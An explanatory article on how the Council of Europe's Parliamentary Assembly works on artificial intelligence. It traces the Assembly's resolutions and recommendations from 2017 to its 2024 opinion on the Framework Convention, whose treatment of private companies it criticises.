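# The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe on artificial intelligence and human rights

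## What is the Parliamentary Assembly, and what can it do about AI?

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe ("the Assembly") brings together members of the national parliaments of 46 European states. It debates matters of common concern, especially human rights, and recommends what governments should do about them, but it cannot pass laws. Since 2017 it has adopted a series of texts on artificial intelligence, including a package in October 2020 that called for a binding treaty. Governments adopted such a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in 2024. Whether the Assembly deserves much credit for that depends partly on what it can make governments do, which is less than readers might expect of a parliamentary body.

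The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is not part of the European Union, though people often confuse the two, partly because the EU adopted the Council of Europe's flag and anthem. Its members include every EU country as well as others such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and Switzerland. The EU can pass laws that bind its members directly, whereas the Council of Europe works largely through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The European Parliament is an EU body, and voters elect its members directly, unlike members of the Assembly.

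The Council of Europe's founding Statute gives it two main organs, the Assembly and the Committee of Ministers. The Committee represents governments, takes the executive decisions and adopts the treaties. The European Court of Human Rights is separate from both. It rules on complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and states have to comply with its judgments. The Assembly elects the Court's judges, choosing one from each state's list of three candidates, but has no part in deciding cases.

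The Assembly has 306 seats, and the representatives who hold them have substitutes who can sit and vote in their place. National parliaments elect or appoint both from their own members, and each delegation should reflect the balance of parties in its parliament as far as its size allows. The full Assembly meets four times a year, for about a week each time. Its members are primarily national legislators, so someone who votes in Strasbourg for a text urging parliaments to regulate AI can also propose the law at home.

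### Resolutions, recommendations and opinions

The Assembly acts by adopting texts, and the type of text determines who has to respond. A resolution expresses the Assembly's own position. A recommendation asks the Committee of Ministers for something that governments can do but the Assembly cannot. An opinion gives the Assembly's view on a matter before the Committee of Ministers, such as a draft treaty, the budget or an application for membership. The definitions and majorities below follow the Assembly's new rulebook, *Restructuring and streamlining of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure*, which takes effect in January 2027. It reorganises the existing rules without significantly changing their substance, according to a May 2026 memorandum by the Assembly's rules committee.

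| Text | Addressee | Votes needed | Response due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Usually states, national parliaments or international institutions | Majority of votes cast | None |
| Recommendation | Committee of Ministers | Two thirds of votes cast | A joint reply from the governments |
| Opinion | Committee of Ministers | Two thirds of votes cast | None, though a treaty cannot go ahead without this step |

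One report often leads to both a resolution and a recommendation. Six of the seven subjects in the October 2020 package did, according to the list in the Assembly's leaflet *Artificial Intelligence*. Resolutions mostly contain proposals for national legislatures and for European or international institutions, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey of bodies that advise parliaments on technology. Governments have to answer only the recommendations.

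The opinion looks like the strongest of these instruments, since the Committee of Ministers needs one before it adopts a treaty. Agence Europe, in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, called the vote on the draft Framework Convention "indispensable" to the procedure. But an opinion comes very late. The draft was formally referred to the Assembly's Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights on 15 April 2024, the committee's report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is dated 16 April, and the Assembly voted on 18 April. By then the negotiators had settled the text, so the Assembly could record its regrets, but the Committee of Ministers could adopt the treaty without acting on them.

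### From a motion to a vote

A text normally begins as a motion of at most 300 words. At least 20 members from at least five national delegations must sign it, unless a committee proposes it within its own field. If the President finds the motion in order, it goes to the Bureau, which organises the Assembly's business. The Bureau can send it to a committee for a report, ask other committees for their opinion on that report, circulate the motion for information only, or take no action. The Assembly or its Standing Committee must then ratify the Bureau's decision.

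When a committee receives a motion for report, it appoints a rapporteur, the member who prepares the report and drafts the accompanying texts. The referral lapses after two years unless the Assembly extends it, and most of that time can pass before anyone outside the committee sees a draft. A report on human rights and AI in the public sector is typical. According to the legal affairs committee's *Work programme* (2026), the referral dates from April 2025, and the committee appointed Gala Veldhoen, a Dutch member, as rapporteur that June. It considered her introductory memorandum in October and exchanged views with two British parliamentarians in December. In February 2026 the report had no date for debate. Other rapporteurs in the same programme held hearings with experts or went on fact-finding visits.

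After the committee approves a draft, the report is circulated at least two weeks before the session opens. Any five members can propose an amendment. The Assembly debates the report, votes on the amendments and then votes on the whole text. A vote is valid however few members take part, unless a sixth of the representatives, from at least five delegations, support a request to check the quorum. The quorum is a third of the representatives.

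Between sessions, the Standing Committee can adopt a committee's texts on the Assembly's behalf, and they then count as texts of the Assembly. Under the rulebook still in force, the *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly* (1999), the Standing Committee consists of the President and Vice-Presidents together with the chairs of the political groups, national delegations and general committees. It meets at least twice a year and never while the Assembly is in session. Except in urgent cases, the chair of the committee that prepared a report, or ten members of the Standing Committee, can ask to move the report to the full Assembly. The request needs two thirds of the votes cast. The Standing Committee adopted a new version of the rulebook on 22 May 2026 in Resolution 2656, *Restructuring and streamlining of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure* (2026).

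### Which committees handle AI

The Assembly has six thematic committees: political affairs; legal affairs and human rights; social affairs and health; migration; culture and science; and equality. A motion goes to whichever one fits its subject, so no single committee is responsible for all work on AI. The Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights, which has 81 seats, was working on several AI files in February 2026. Besides Veldhoen's report, it was preparing one on parliaments' own use of AI and taking a motion on AI in warfare into account in a wider report on humanitarian law.

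The Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights is part of this legal affairs committee, which approved the sub-committee's terms of reference on 13 December 2018. The sub-committee is meant to consider how well Council of Europe standards on human rights and the rule of law work as machine learning and other forms of AI come into use. The terms cover privacy, criminal justice and legal liability for what AI systems do. The sub-committee also looks for areas that need more regulation or international co-operation, and follows governments' work on AI within the Council of Europe.

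Those are tasks of study and scrutiny. The full committee and its rapporteurs are responsible for the AI reports in the work programme, and only the Assembly, or the Standing Committee on its behalf, can turn a draft into an official position. The sub-committee's existence is also not guaranteed. According to a Council of Europe record, the legal affairs committee agreed to set it up again for 2024, at a meeting where Thomas Schneider, then chair of the treaty negotiations, also spoke. Belén Hoyo of Spain chaired the sub-committee in February 2026.

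### Recommendation 2102, from motion to reply

The Assembly's first recommendation in this series illustrates the whole procedure. On 24 June 2015 Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French Socialist, tabled a motion entitled *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2015). Of its 24 signatories, 18 were French and the other six came from five other delegations, so it narrowly met the cross-national requirement. "Technological convergence" meant the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The signatories were thinking of driverless vehicles, robot carers in the home, brain-computer interfaces and military uses, and they worried about who would be responsible for what robots did.

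The motion went to the Committee on Culture, Science, Education and Media in September 2015, with Le Déaut as rapporteur. The legal affairs committee gave an opinion on his report in April 2017. Such an opinion is an internal step, unlike the formal opinion that the Assembly gives on a treaty. The legal affairs committee's rapporteur, Boriss Cilevičs of Latvia, wrote in his explanatory memorandum that the committee lacked the expertise for a legal view because very little such expertise existed anywhere, and he suggested a fuller report later.

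He nonetheless proposed four amendments, and the final text includes all four with only small changes of wording. The most important concerned responsibility. The European Parliament had recently asked the European Commission to consider giving robots a special legal status to establish who is liable for damage. Cilevičs preferred to keep humans accountable in all circumstances. Under his clause, the creators, owners and managers of an AI system cannot escape accountability for human rights violations by citing the system's "independent" decisions, even if no human ordered the harmful act.

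The Assembly adopted Recommendation 2102 (2017) on 28 April 2017, 22 months after the motion. Le Déaut and his colleagues had asked for a resolution, but the Assembly adopted a recommendation, so the Committee of Ministers had to reply.

The requests in it vary a good deal in force. The Assembly *called on* the Committee of Ministers to finish modernising Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on data protection, "without further delay", and to define a framework for care robots and assistive technologies within its disability strategy. The Assembly then *proposed* guidelines on a much longer list of subjects, without naming who should write them. These include Cilevičs's clause on human responsibility, common standards for courts that use AI, and the principle that every machine must remain under human control and any power it holds must be revocable. The list also includes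 new rights, among them a right to refuse profiling or location tracking and a right for elderly and disabled people to choose human contact over a robot.

The Assembly was even vaguer about internet governance. It considered it necessary to have "genuine world internet governance" that did not depend on private interests or a handful of states, but it did not ask anyone in particular to bring this about.

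The Committee of Ministers consulted several expert committees on its answer, sending them the recommendation in May 2017. The committee on media and the information society had until 14 June to comment, according to an email that the IRPCoalition forwarded to its members, *Request for CDMSI comments on PACE Recommendation 2102(2017)* (2017). It welcomed the Assembly's attention to the subject and, in its comments of 6 June, linked the recommendation to the Council of Europe's internet governance strategy. The human rights committee, in *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102(2017)* (2017), endorsed the bioethics committee's comments.

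The Committee of Ministers' reply, adopted on 17 October 2017, is courteous but commits governments to very little. The ministers' representatives agreed with the "general thrust" of the recommendation. On data protection, they said they were well aware of the urgency but that negotiations were still going on. The Assembly had its best case on this request, because government experts had finished their part of the work in June 2016 and the delay now lay with the Committee of Ministers itself. In comments appended to the reply, the data protection committee openly regretted that six years had not been enough. On care robots, the ministers' representatives did not agree to define a framework, saying only that further work "could aim at" guidance on access for people with disabilities.

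They only "noted" the proposed guidelines and added that existing activities would deal with some of them. They responded to the passage on transparency and accountability by listing the new data protection rules under negotiation, an older recommendation on profiling and another on business and human rights. Some of this is relevant to who is responsible for harm done by an AI system, but none of it directly addresses Cilevičs's clause. The reply does not mention AI in courts or keeping machines under human control. It also omits internet governance, although one of the expert committees had supplied a link to existing policy.

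The reply had some substance. It announced that the data protection committee would look specifically at AI in 2018 and 2019, and it asked the human rights committee to bear the Assembly's concerns in mind when it returned to a 2014 text on older people. But the data protection committee had itself proposed the work on AI, and most of the rest was already in progress. The Assembly can oblige governments to answer a recommendation, but not to answer every point, explain a refusal or start anything new. A long list of proposals that doesn't make clear who should act on each one makes it easier for governments to choose which to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Assembly can ask again in narrower terms, and in October 2020 it asked for a treaty.

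## What did the October 2020 texts ask for?

The Standing Committee, meeting by videoconference, adopted the AI package on the Assembly's behalf on 22 October 2020. It considered seven reports, which Cabrera Blázquez, in *Parliamentary Assembly* (2020), lists as covering democratic governance, policing and criminal justice, discrimination, brain-computer interfaces, health care, labour markets and autonomous vehicles. Some press accounts give fewer. Leblanc, in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, counted five, leaving out discrimination and brain-computer interfaces.

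By then governments were already looking into a treaty. In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers had set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and CAHAI expected to adopt its study in December 2020. The Assembly's work had begun earlier, with the September 2018 motion behind the criminal justice report, but by the time it voted, it was mainly trying to influence a study that was nearly finished.

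### Five principles for every report

The reports share an appendix that describes AI and sets out five ethical principles. In *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence*, Deborah Bergamini (2020) wrote that all the Assembly's reports on AI should follow the appendix. The right-hand column below illustrates the principles with the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

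| Principle | What it requires | In a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can understand how a system works and how it produces its results | The bank can tell an applicant what led to a refusal |
| Justice and fairness | Impartial, consistent treatment without discrimination, and a way to challenge results | A rejected applicant can contest the decision and obtain redress |
| Human responsibility | A human answers for any decision affecting individual rights, with defined legal liability | The bank cannot blame the software |
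| Safety and security | The system is robust, resists outside interference and does not take unintended actions | Outsiders cannot tamper with the scores |
| Privacy | The system complies with EU data protection law and Convention 108, as applicable | The bank has a lawful basis for using the applicant's data |

According to the appendix, research has found extensive agreement on these principles. That agreement may not be very useful. Bergamini observed that published guidelines share generic principles but seem to "sharply disagree" about what to do in practice.

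The appendix says developers should build the principles into a system from the start, an approach it calls "ethics by design", and should assess the system's effects on human rights. It also says safeguards should become stricter as the possible harm increases, from voluntary company charters for the least sensitive uses to binding law for the most sensitive.

### A treaty and a supervisor

Resolution 2341, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), is the general text of the package. In it the Assembly called voluntary company principles "inadequate and insufficient" for regulating AI, because they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight and accountability. Bergamini, an Italian member of the centre-right group, argued this more fully. She accepted that ethical codes give developers a shared language and give others a standard for judging their conduct later,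 but objected that nobody can hold a company to them. She mentioned Google, which launched an outside ethics board in 2019 and closed it less than two weeks later, after a controversy over its membership.

The Assembly therefore wanted a legally binding instrument, and in the accompanying recommendation it suggested a convention. It wanted the instrument to make AI comply with Council of Europe standards throughout its design, development and use, and to give effect to the five principles. The instrument should also limit how states and private actors use AI to interfere in elections, spread misinformation or control people, and promote good uses, such as fighting corruption and making government more accountable.

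Some of these requests would be hard to write into a treaty. For example, the Assembly listed "contributing to rising populism" among the harms to prevent or limit, but it did not define populism, and voters in a democracy are entitled to support populist parties.

The Assembly warned that large companies which put shareholders' profits above the common good may threaten the democratic order, and it wanted the treaty to place them under democratic oversight. Bergamini cited internal Facebook research, according to which 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from the company's own recommendation tools. Resolution 2341 calls for social media platforms to reveal more about what drives their algorithms, give users more control over them and examine their effects on human rights more systematically.

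The Assembly also asked for an "independent and proactive" supervisory mechanism with technical, legal and ethical expertise. Bergamini said the mechanism had to act before companies put a system into use, because big companies can usually afford a fine, however large, and the damage is often very difficult to undo afterwards.

This is a good argument for a supervisor with the power to stop a product, but the Assembly did not ask for that power or say whether the body should be national or international. It also wanted the mechanism to involve "all relevant stakeholders", which elsewhere in the resolution includes the major AI companies. It did not explain how a supervisor that included them would stay independent.

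### Criminal justice: the case of a reoffending score

Boriss Cilevičs, the Latvian Socialist who had written the 2017 clause on human responsibility, was rapporteur on policing and criminal justice. Police and courts can search, arrest and imprison people, and the data they hold reflects past discrimination. In Resolution 2342, *Justice by algorithm* (2020), the Assembly asked states to adopt 13 safeguards. These are easier to judge when applied to a particular tool.

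A court might buy software that labels defendants as low, medium or high risk to help judges decide whom to detain before trial. *Justice by algorithm* (Cilevičs, 2020) examined two real systems that predict reoffending. COMPAS is a commercial product that several US states use for decisions on bail, sentencing or parole. HART was a tool that Durham Police in England developed with Cambridge researchers. If it rated someone medium risk, officers could offer them a four-month programme instead of prosecution.

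Before the court introduces its tool, the state needs a law regulating AI in criminal justice, and the tool and its data must have a legal basis. The authorities must consult the public, state what the tool is for and confirm that it works in that court's conditions, so good results in Florida would not be enough for a court in Latvia. The court also needs its own experts. Michael Veale, a digital rights researcher who spoke to the committee, argued that public bodies without such expertise cannot assess what a supplier offers or refuse it if necessary.

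The court should then check a national register of AI systems in the public sector, because tools that look acceptable separately can cause harm together. If police software sends more patrols to one district, officers will make more arrests there, and those arrests can raise the risk scores of defendants from that district.

The next safeguard is a human rights impact assessment, which must cover bias, but the resolution leaves open the difficult choice between different measures of fairness. Cilevičs described an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that the tool made mistakes at about the same rate for black and white people, but black people were far more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk, and white people to be wrongly labelled low-risk. Other researchers disputed ProPublica's statistics and its reporting. FAIR-PReSONS, a project hosted by the University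 of the Aegean, explains such gaps as a mathematical consequence of balancing different measures of fairness when groups have different reoffending rates.

A made-up example shows how this happens. The tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group 500 people go on to reoffend, and in the second 200 do. In both groups the tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of those it labels high risk do reoffend, so by those two measures it treats the groups identically. But it wrongly labels as high risk 200 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). Unless the tool never wrongly labels anyone high risk, all three measures cannot be equal across groups with different reoffending rates. Those rates are also doubtful, because they usually come from arrest or conviction records, which partly reflect where the police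 choose to look and whom they look for.

Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and the Assembly did not say who should decide or how. Durham Police chose a version of HART that made more "cautious errors", wrongly rating people high risk, to miss fewer dangerous people. ALGO-CARE, a checklist that Marion Oswald and others developed after reviewing HART, is more exacting on this point than the resolution. Its questions include whether the police can justify the rate of false results and accept the consequences.

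Resolution 2342 comes closest to a ban when it says that authorities should use only systems that they can scrutinise and test from within the place of operation. A court could not buy a tool from a supplier that refused to allow this, for example by citing trade secrets. The essential decision-making process must also be explainable to judges and defendants, and courts must be able to review how the authorities introduce and use the system.

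A busy judge might still simply adopt the score. The Assembly named this risk, but it relied on the general principle of human responsibility and did not, for instance, require judges to give independent reasons.

The last element is independent ethical oversight. Cilevičs examined the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England. It had turned down several proposals, and the police had always followed its advice, although they did not have to. But a future police commissioner could abolish the committee, which is a good reason to put such a body into law.

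The Assembly did not ban any use of AI in criminal justice, including facial recognition and predictive policing. Some evidence in the report by the rapporteur, Cilevičs, supports a tougher conclusion. He quoted senior US researchers who wrote in 2019 that technical fixes could not solve the problems of pretrial risk scores and recommended other reforms. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US organisation that had promoted such tools, withdrew its support in July 2020. Cilevičs did not explain why he thought safeguards would work when these critics thought they would not.

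In Europe, these safeguards probably matter more for the police than for the courts at present. Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* describes growing use of profiling and risk assessment by European police and criminal justice authorities. But *AI and administration of criminal justice* (2023), a comparative study, found that only a few countries' judicial authorities used AI to forecast reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) still describe predictive and sentencing tools as in use, being tested or under debate, depending on the jurisdiction.

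### Discrimination and work

Discrimination by an AI system can be very hard to prove. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, and the company may treat the software's workings as a trade secret. In the report *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, the Belgian Socialist Lacroix (2020) warned that AI can perpetuate and worsen existing discrimination. In the resulting Resolution 2343 (2020), which has the same title, the Assembly asked states to ensure that their discrimination laws cover AI and that victims do not face a "disproportionate" burden of proof. It did not ask that companies prove their systems fair. The Assembly also wanted equality bodies, the public agencies that deal with discrimination, to have the powers and money to support people who bring cases.

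The Assembly made its most specific requests to national parliaments. It asked them to require the government to notify them before deploying AI that may affect people's rights, and to require the authorities to list such systems in a public register. Parliaments could adopt both rules without waiting for a treaty.

The labour resolution also deals with hiring, but it covers much more. In the report *Artificial intelligence and labour markets*, Schennach (2020), an Austrian Socialist, expected the effects of AI on work to depend on how governments regulate it and what values guide its use. In Resolution 2345, *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2020), the Assembly wanted the law to treat AI as "high risk" when it is used in recruitment or otherwise affects workers' rights. It also wanted developers to always notify people when they are in contact with AI. The firmest limit in the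 text is that public bodies such as employment services should use only algorithms that are mature and respect rights.

The Assembly asked for special precautions on consent and privacy in workplace surveillance. Consent is a weak protection here, because an employee who depends on the job may not feel free to refuse. The Assembly committed least to the boldest ideas in the resolution, asking states only to consider "studying" a guaranteed basic income and "examining" a robot tax, a tax on automation to soften its effect on workers.

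### Vehicles and health care

Ziya Altunyaldiz of Turkey, named as rapporteur in the Assembly's news item *'Autonomous' vehicles*, dealt with legal responsibility when nobody is driving. Criminal law punishes people, so if an automated system commits a traffic offence while working as designed, there may be no one to hold liable. Resolution 2346, *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (2020), calls this a "responsibility gap". For compensation, the Assembly suggested strict liability, which means an injured person need not prove that anyone was at fault. It also thought governments might have to standardise how these cars are programmed to choose whom to protect in a crash. Buyers may prefer a car that protects its occupants first, and manufacturers competing for those buyers may not adequately protect everyone else.

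The Assembly also asked GRVA, a United Nations working party on automated vehicles, to assess the human rights effects of its future rules. The Council of Europe (2020) sent the request within a week, and GRVA agreed to follow it. But the work GRVA planned fell short of the assessment the Assembly wanted. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, GRVA would collect existing material on automated vehicles and human rights.

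On health care the Assembly adopted only a recommendation. The rapporteur, Turkish Socialist Selin Sayek Böke, was concerned in her report, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), that hospitals and companies were introducing AI much faster than the law could adapt. In Recommendation 2185, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), the Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers to instruct CAHAI to prepare a dedicated legal instrument on AI, preferably binding and open to countries outside the Council of Europe.

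The health text sets a clearer limit on AI than the labour and vehicle texts do. AI must not replace human judgment completely, and trained health professionals must always validate AI-enabled decisions in professional care. States should also have independent institutions screen medical AI, put it through a thorough authorisation process and clarify who is liable for harm. The Assembly was less sure about privacy. It acknowledged that restrictions on health data can distort an AI system's analysis, and it asked states to discuss the balance between privacy and the use of health data.

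### Do people need new rights over their brains?

A brain-computer interface records or stimulates brain activity and uses an algorithm to decode or create the signals. Such a device might let a paralysed person speak or move a robotic arm. In *The brain-computer interface* (2020), the rapporteur Olivier Becht, a French liberal, feared that the same technology could read thoughts that people cannot choose to hide.

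The Assembly responded with the strictest language of the package in Resolution 2344, *The brain-computer interface* (2020). It said that states should prohibit research aimed at purposes incompatible with human rights, and that nobody should use the technology against a person's will. It also said that humans acting on their "natural", unenhanced consciousness must remain the only decision-makers. That last rule could cause problems because the Assembly did not say how it would apply in cases such as a patient whose implant treats a mood disorder.

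The resolution also asks states to consider creating "neurorights". Becht took four of them from researchers including the bioethicist Marcello Ienca. Cognitive liberty would protect control over one's own consciousness, and mental privacy would prevent others from observing unconscious mental processes without consent. Mental integrity would protect against harmful "brain-hacking", and psychological continuity would protect a person's sense of remaining the same person over time. The Assembly's Recommendation 2184 (2020) asks the Committee of Ministers to have its bioethics committee consider adding such rights to the European Convention on Human Rights through a protocol.

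Critics doubt that new rights are necessary. *NeuroRights*, an overview of the debate, reports that many think existing law on privacy, dignity, liberty and integrity already protects what matters. It cites a July 2024 European Parliament report that warned against "rights inflation", in which adding rights too freely devalues them all. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz takes a similar position in UOC's *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*. *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* (2023) argues more narrowly that the risks come through data, so careful use of data protection law is the better answer.

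Supporters reply that protection under existing rights begins too late. Becht argued that freedom of thought protects what a person thinks, whereas cognitive liberty protects the brain's ability to produce thoughts without interference. In *On Neurorights*, Ienca (2021) defines neurorights as basic rules for protecting the brain and mind, a definition that includes existing principles as well as new ones.

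Opinions also differed on when limits were needed. Greg Corrado of Google told Becht that current interfaces raised no ethical risks, and many of the experts Becht met in California agreed. Becht accepted that existing rules might be adequate for now but thought they would soon fall behind, so he considered early limits a simple precaution.

That is a good reason to regulate early, but it does not show that new human rights are needed. One of Becht's most concrete examples, a brain scan that works as a lie detector, could by his own account violate the existing protection against self-incrimination. Supporters of new rights would have a stronger case if they could identify a likely abuse that courts could not address under current rights. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee left the question open in 2019, and its successor later commissioned Andorno's *Analysis of the existing European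 human rights framework*, which examines how far existing rights apply. Chile moved faster, and its Senate approved a constitutional reform on psychic integrity in April 2021, according to Fundación Bankinter's *What are 'neurorights'*.

### What has dated

The description of AI in the common appendix is now out of date. It describes "all current forms of AI" as narrow, each dedicated to a single task, and places anything more general in the future. Cilevičs illustrated recent progress with a text generator that OpenAI had declined to release because it was too easy to abuse. Today people use a single model to write, program, interpret images and do mathematical research.

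This affects some of the demands more than others. A court that uses a general-purpose model to summarise case files can still state that purpose, test the model on the task and enter it in a register. Rules for developers are harder to apply. The appendix ties the strength of the safeguards to a system's "intended and foreseeable uses", and a company that releases a general-purpose model cannot list most of these in advance. The health rule has a gap for a similar reason. It requires a professional to check AI-enabled decisions in professional care, but it does not cover someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

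## How much of what the Assembly wanted is in the 2024 treaty?

The Assembly got the binding AI treaty it wanted, but governments let each state choose its own approach to the duties of private companies, the point the Assembly had pressed hardest. The Assembly then proposed eleven amendments to the draft, and none of them is in the final articles.

### How governments came to negotiate

In Recommendation 2181 (2020), part of the October package, the Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers to support a binding instrument that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, apply to "all stakeholders" and include ways to make states implement it. The Assembly also welcomed the work of CAHAI, which was already studying the question.

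CAHAI completed its study that December and concluded that a suitable framework would probably combine binding and non-binding instruments. In Hamburg on 21 May 2021, the Committee of Ministers made this work a priority. It told the ministers' deputies to look particularly at a binding instrument of general principles, with further instruments for specific sectors, so that negotiations could start by May 2022. The Committee did not yet commit itself, and the deputies were still to examine "the full range of possible options".

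The replies to the Assembly came after this decision, between June 2021 and April 2022, and mostly repeated it. The reply to Recommendation 2181 is mostly a long quotation from the Hamburg decision, which cites CAHAI's study but not the Assembly. On discrimination, the ministers promised to "bear in mind" the Assembly's concerns. On labour, they said CAHAI had received the Assembly's recommendations, and pointed out that the Revised European Social Charter already guarantees many rights at work. They were least receptive on health, where they said that health care as such was outside CAHAI's mandate and warned that "disproportionately strict regulations" could leave Europeans at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere.

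Two of the replies describe work on particular sectors. In the reply on automated vehicles, the ministers said that the European Committee on Crime Problems, a body of government experts, would draft an instrument on criminal responsibility for harm these vehicles cause. The problem it would address is close to the "responsibility gap" the Assembly had described, but the experts had been discussing AI and criminal liability since 2018. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law*, the drafting committee met in November 2021 and June 2022. A later Council of Europe document gave the end of 2025 as the expected date for an instrument on AI and criminal liability.

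The ministers' reply on brain-computer interfaces came closer to what the Assembly had asked for. The bioethics committee had published a report on neurotechnology and then held a round table with the OECD on whether new rights were needed. The committee's successor was to develop the conclusions, but the ministers did not commit to a protocol on neurorights.

### In the negotiating room

The CAI, CAHAI's successor, negotiated the treaty at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The EU and 11 states from outside the Council of Europe took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

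The Assembly had access too, but it was limited. Þórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic Socialist who chaired the sub-committee on AI in 2022 and 2023, went to several plenary meetings and submitted comments and drafting proposals. She could not attend the drafting group, which met before each plenary and admitted only potential parties to the treaty. Ævarsdóttir, who later became rapporteur for the Assembly's opinion, wrote that this group settled some compromises at the very last stage, leaving the plenary no time for "meaningful analysis and debate".

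The CAI sent the draft to the Committee of Ministers on 15 March 2024. The Assembly gave its opinion on 18 April, and the Committee adopted the treaty on 17 May. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### What the treaty requires

States that join the treaty must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state whose existing laws are good enough can therefore "maintain" them without passing new ones. The Council of Europe (2024) adds in its explanatory report that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights.

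The treaty includes all five of the Assembly's principles in some form, in articles on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. States must also respect human dignity and individual autonomy. They must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems throughout their use, and provide remedies when these systems violate human rights. Each state must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance. States must also report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined, within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that.

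Under the treaty, if a reoffending score like the one in the criminal justice report could significantly affect a defendant's rights, the defendant should have enough information, where appropriate, to contest the resulting decision, and must have a way to complain. The state must also manage the risk of discrimination. But it does not have to list the tool in a public register or refuse a supplier who won't let the authorities test it where they use it, both of which the Assembly asked for in 2020.

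The Assembly also wanted developers always to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, but the treaty requires states only to "seek to ensure" notification, as appropriate for the context.

On enforcement, the Conference of the Parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but its recommendations are not binding. The "independent and proactive" supervision the Assembly wanted therefore depends on the powers each state gives its own oversight body.

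### How much credit does the Assembly deserve?

The best official evidence of the Assembly's influence is the explanatory report's list of documents that negotiators took into account, where a footnote names all the 2020 resolutions and recommendations on AI. But the list also contains texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU, and it does not link any of them to a particular clause. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, a legal commentary written shortly before the ministers adopted the treaty, includes the Assembly's texts in much the same list of documents that "influenced the negotiations", but it does not trace any clause to them either. When the Committee of Ministers sent over the draft, its secretary praised the Assembly's "initiatives and constructive role", though such praise is to be expected in a letter of that kind.

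The overlap between the treaty and the 2020 texts is weak evidence that the Assembly influenced the treaty, since many other bodies wanted the same things. The Assembly's less common requests are a better test, and the treaty includes neither neurorights nor a specific obligation to use AI to improve democracy, for example by making government more accountable.

The Assembly's strongest claim to influence is probably that it backed a binding treaty before governments had decided on one. It adopted Recommendation 2181 two months before CAHAI finished its study and seven months before the Hamburg ministerial session, with the support of politicians who would later vote on ratification at home. That may have helped the governments that already wanted a treaty. But CAHAI would have delivered its study anyway, and in their replies the ministers do not credit the Assembly with changing their minds.

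### Why states can choose how to treat companies

Article 3.1 requires states to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so a company that runs a risk score for a court is covered. For all other private activity, such as one company selling a hiring tool to another, a state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

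The second option requires very little of states. According to the explanatory report, a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may rely on voluntary measures. The state must do something about private companies, but it may choose measures that do not bind them. In 2020 the Assembly had rejected voluntary company principles as inadequate for this reason.

Negotiators arrived at this wording late. The December 2023 draft had three options, of which option A treated public and private actors alike and the other two gave states a looser duty towards the private sector. Before the last plenary, new versions appeared that would have let a state opt out of covering companies. Ævarsdóttir preferred option A but would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because the treaty would then have covered companies unless a state expressly excluded them, which the final text does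 not do.

She attributes the compromise to some states' refusal to accept equal treatment and to "enormous pressure" to agree on something. She does not name the states, but campaigners had written to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, about the same problem. They argued that if Washington was worried about conflicts with US law, it should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. The European Commission tried to keep companies within the treaty's scope, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.

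The negotiators publicly justified their approach as a way to allow flexibility. The explanatory report refers to differences between legal systems and the very wide range of uses of AI. It adds that some states may not apply the full obligations to companies, but that the drafters expect those states to develop their approach over time. The argument for flexibility is reasonable. Many of the largest AI developers are American, and a stricter treaty without the United States would mainly have bound European governments, most of which already had to apply EU rules on AI. But the argument depends on the United States and other non-European states joining.

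### Opinion 303

The Assembly adopted Opinion 303 by 66 votes to none, with no abstentions. Those votes represented less than a quarter of its seats, but the vote was valid. The Assembly "warmly" welcomed the draft as the first international treaty on AI, praised its potential global reach and was satisfied that it contained most of the 2020 principles. It also approved of protecting democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights. It would have preferred privacy and equality to appear as rights that people hold instead of as general principles. It would also have liked a clearer duty to tell citizens when authorities use AI in procedures that lead to binding decisions.

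The Assembly's main objection was to Article 3.1.b, which it called a "significant loophole". States already have a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from abuses by private actors, and the Assembly thought the choice the article gives states went against that principle. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, CAHAI and the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which observed the talks, had also wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

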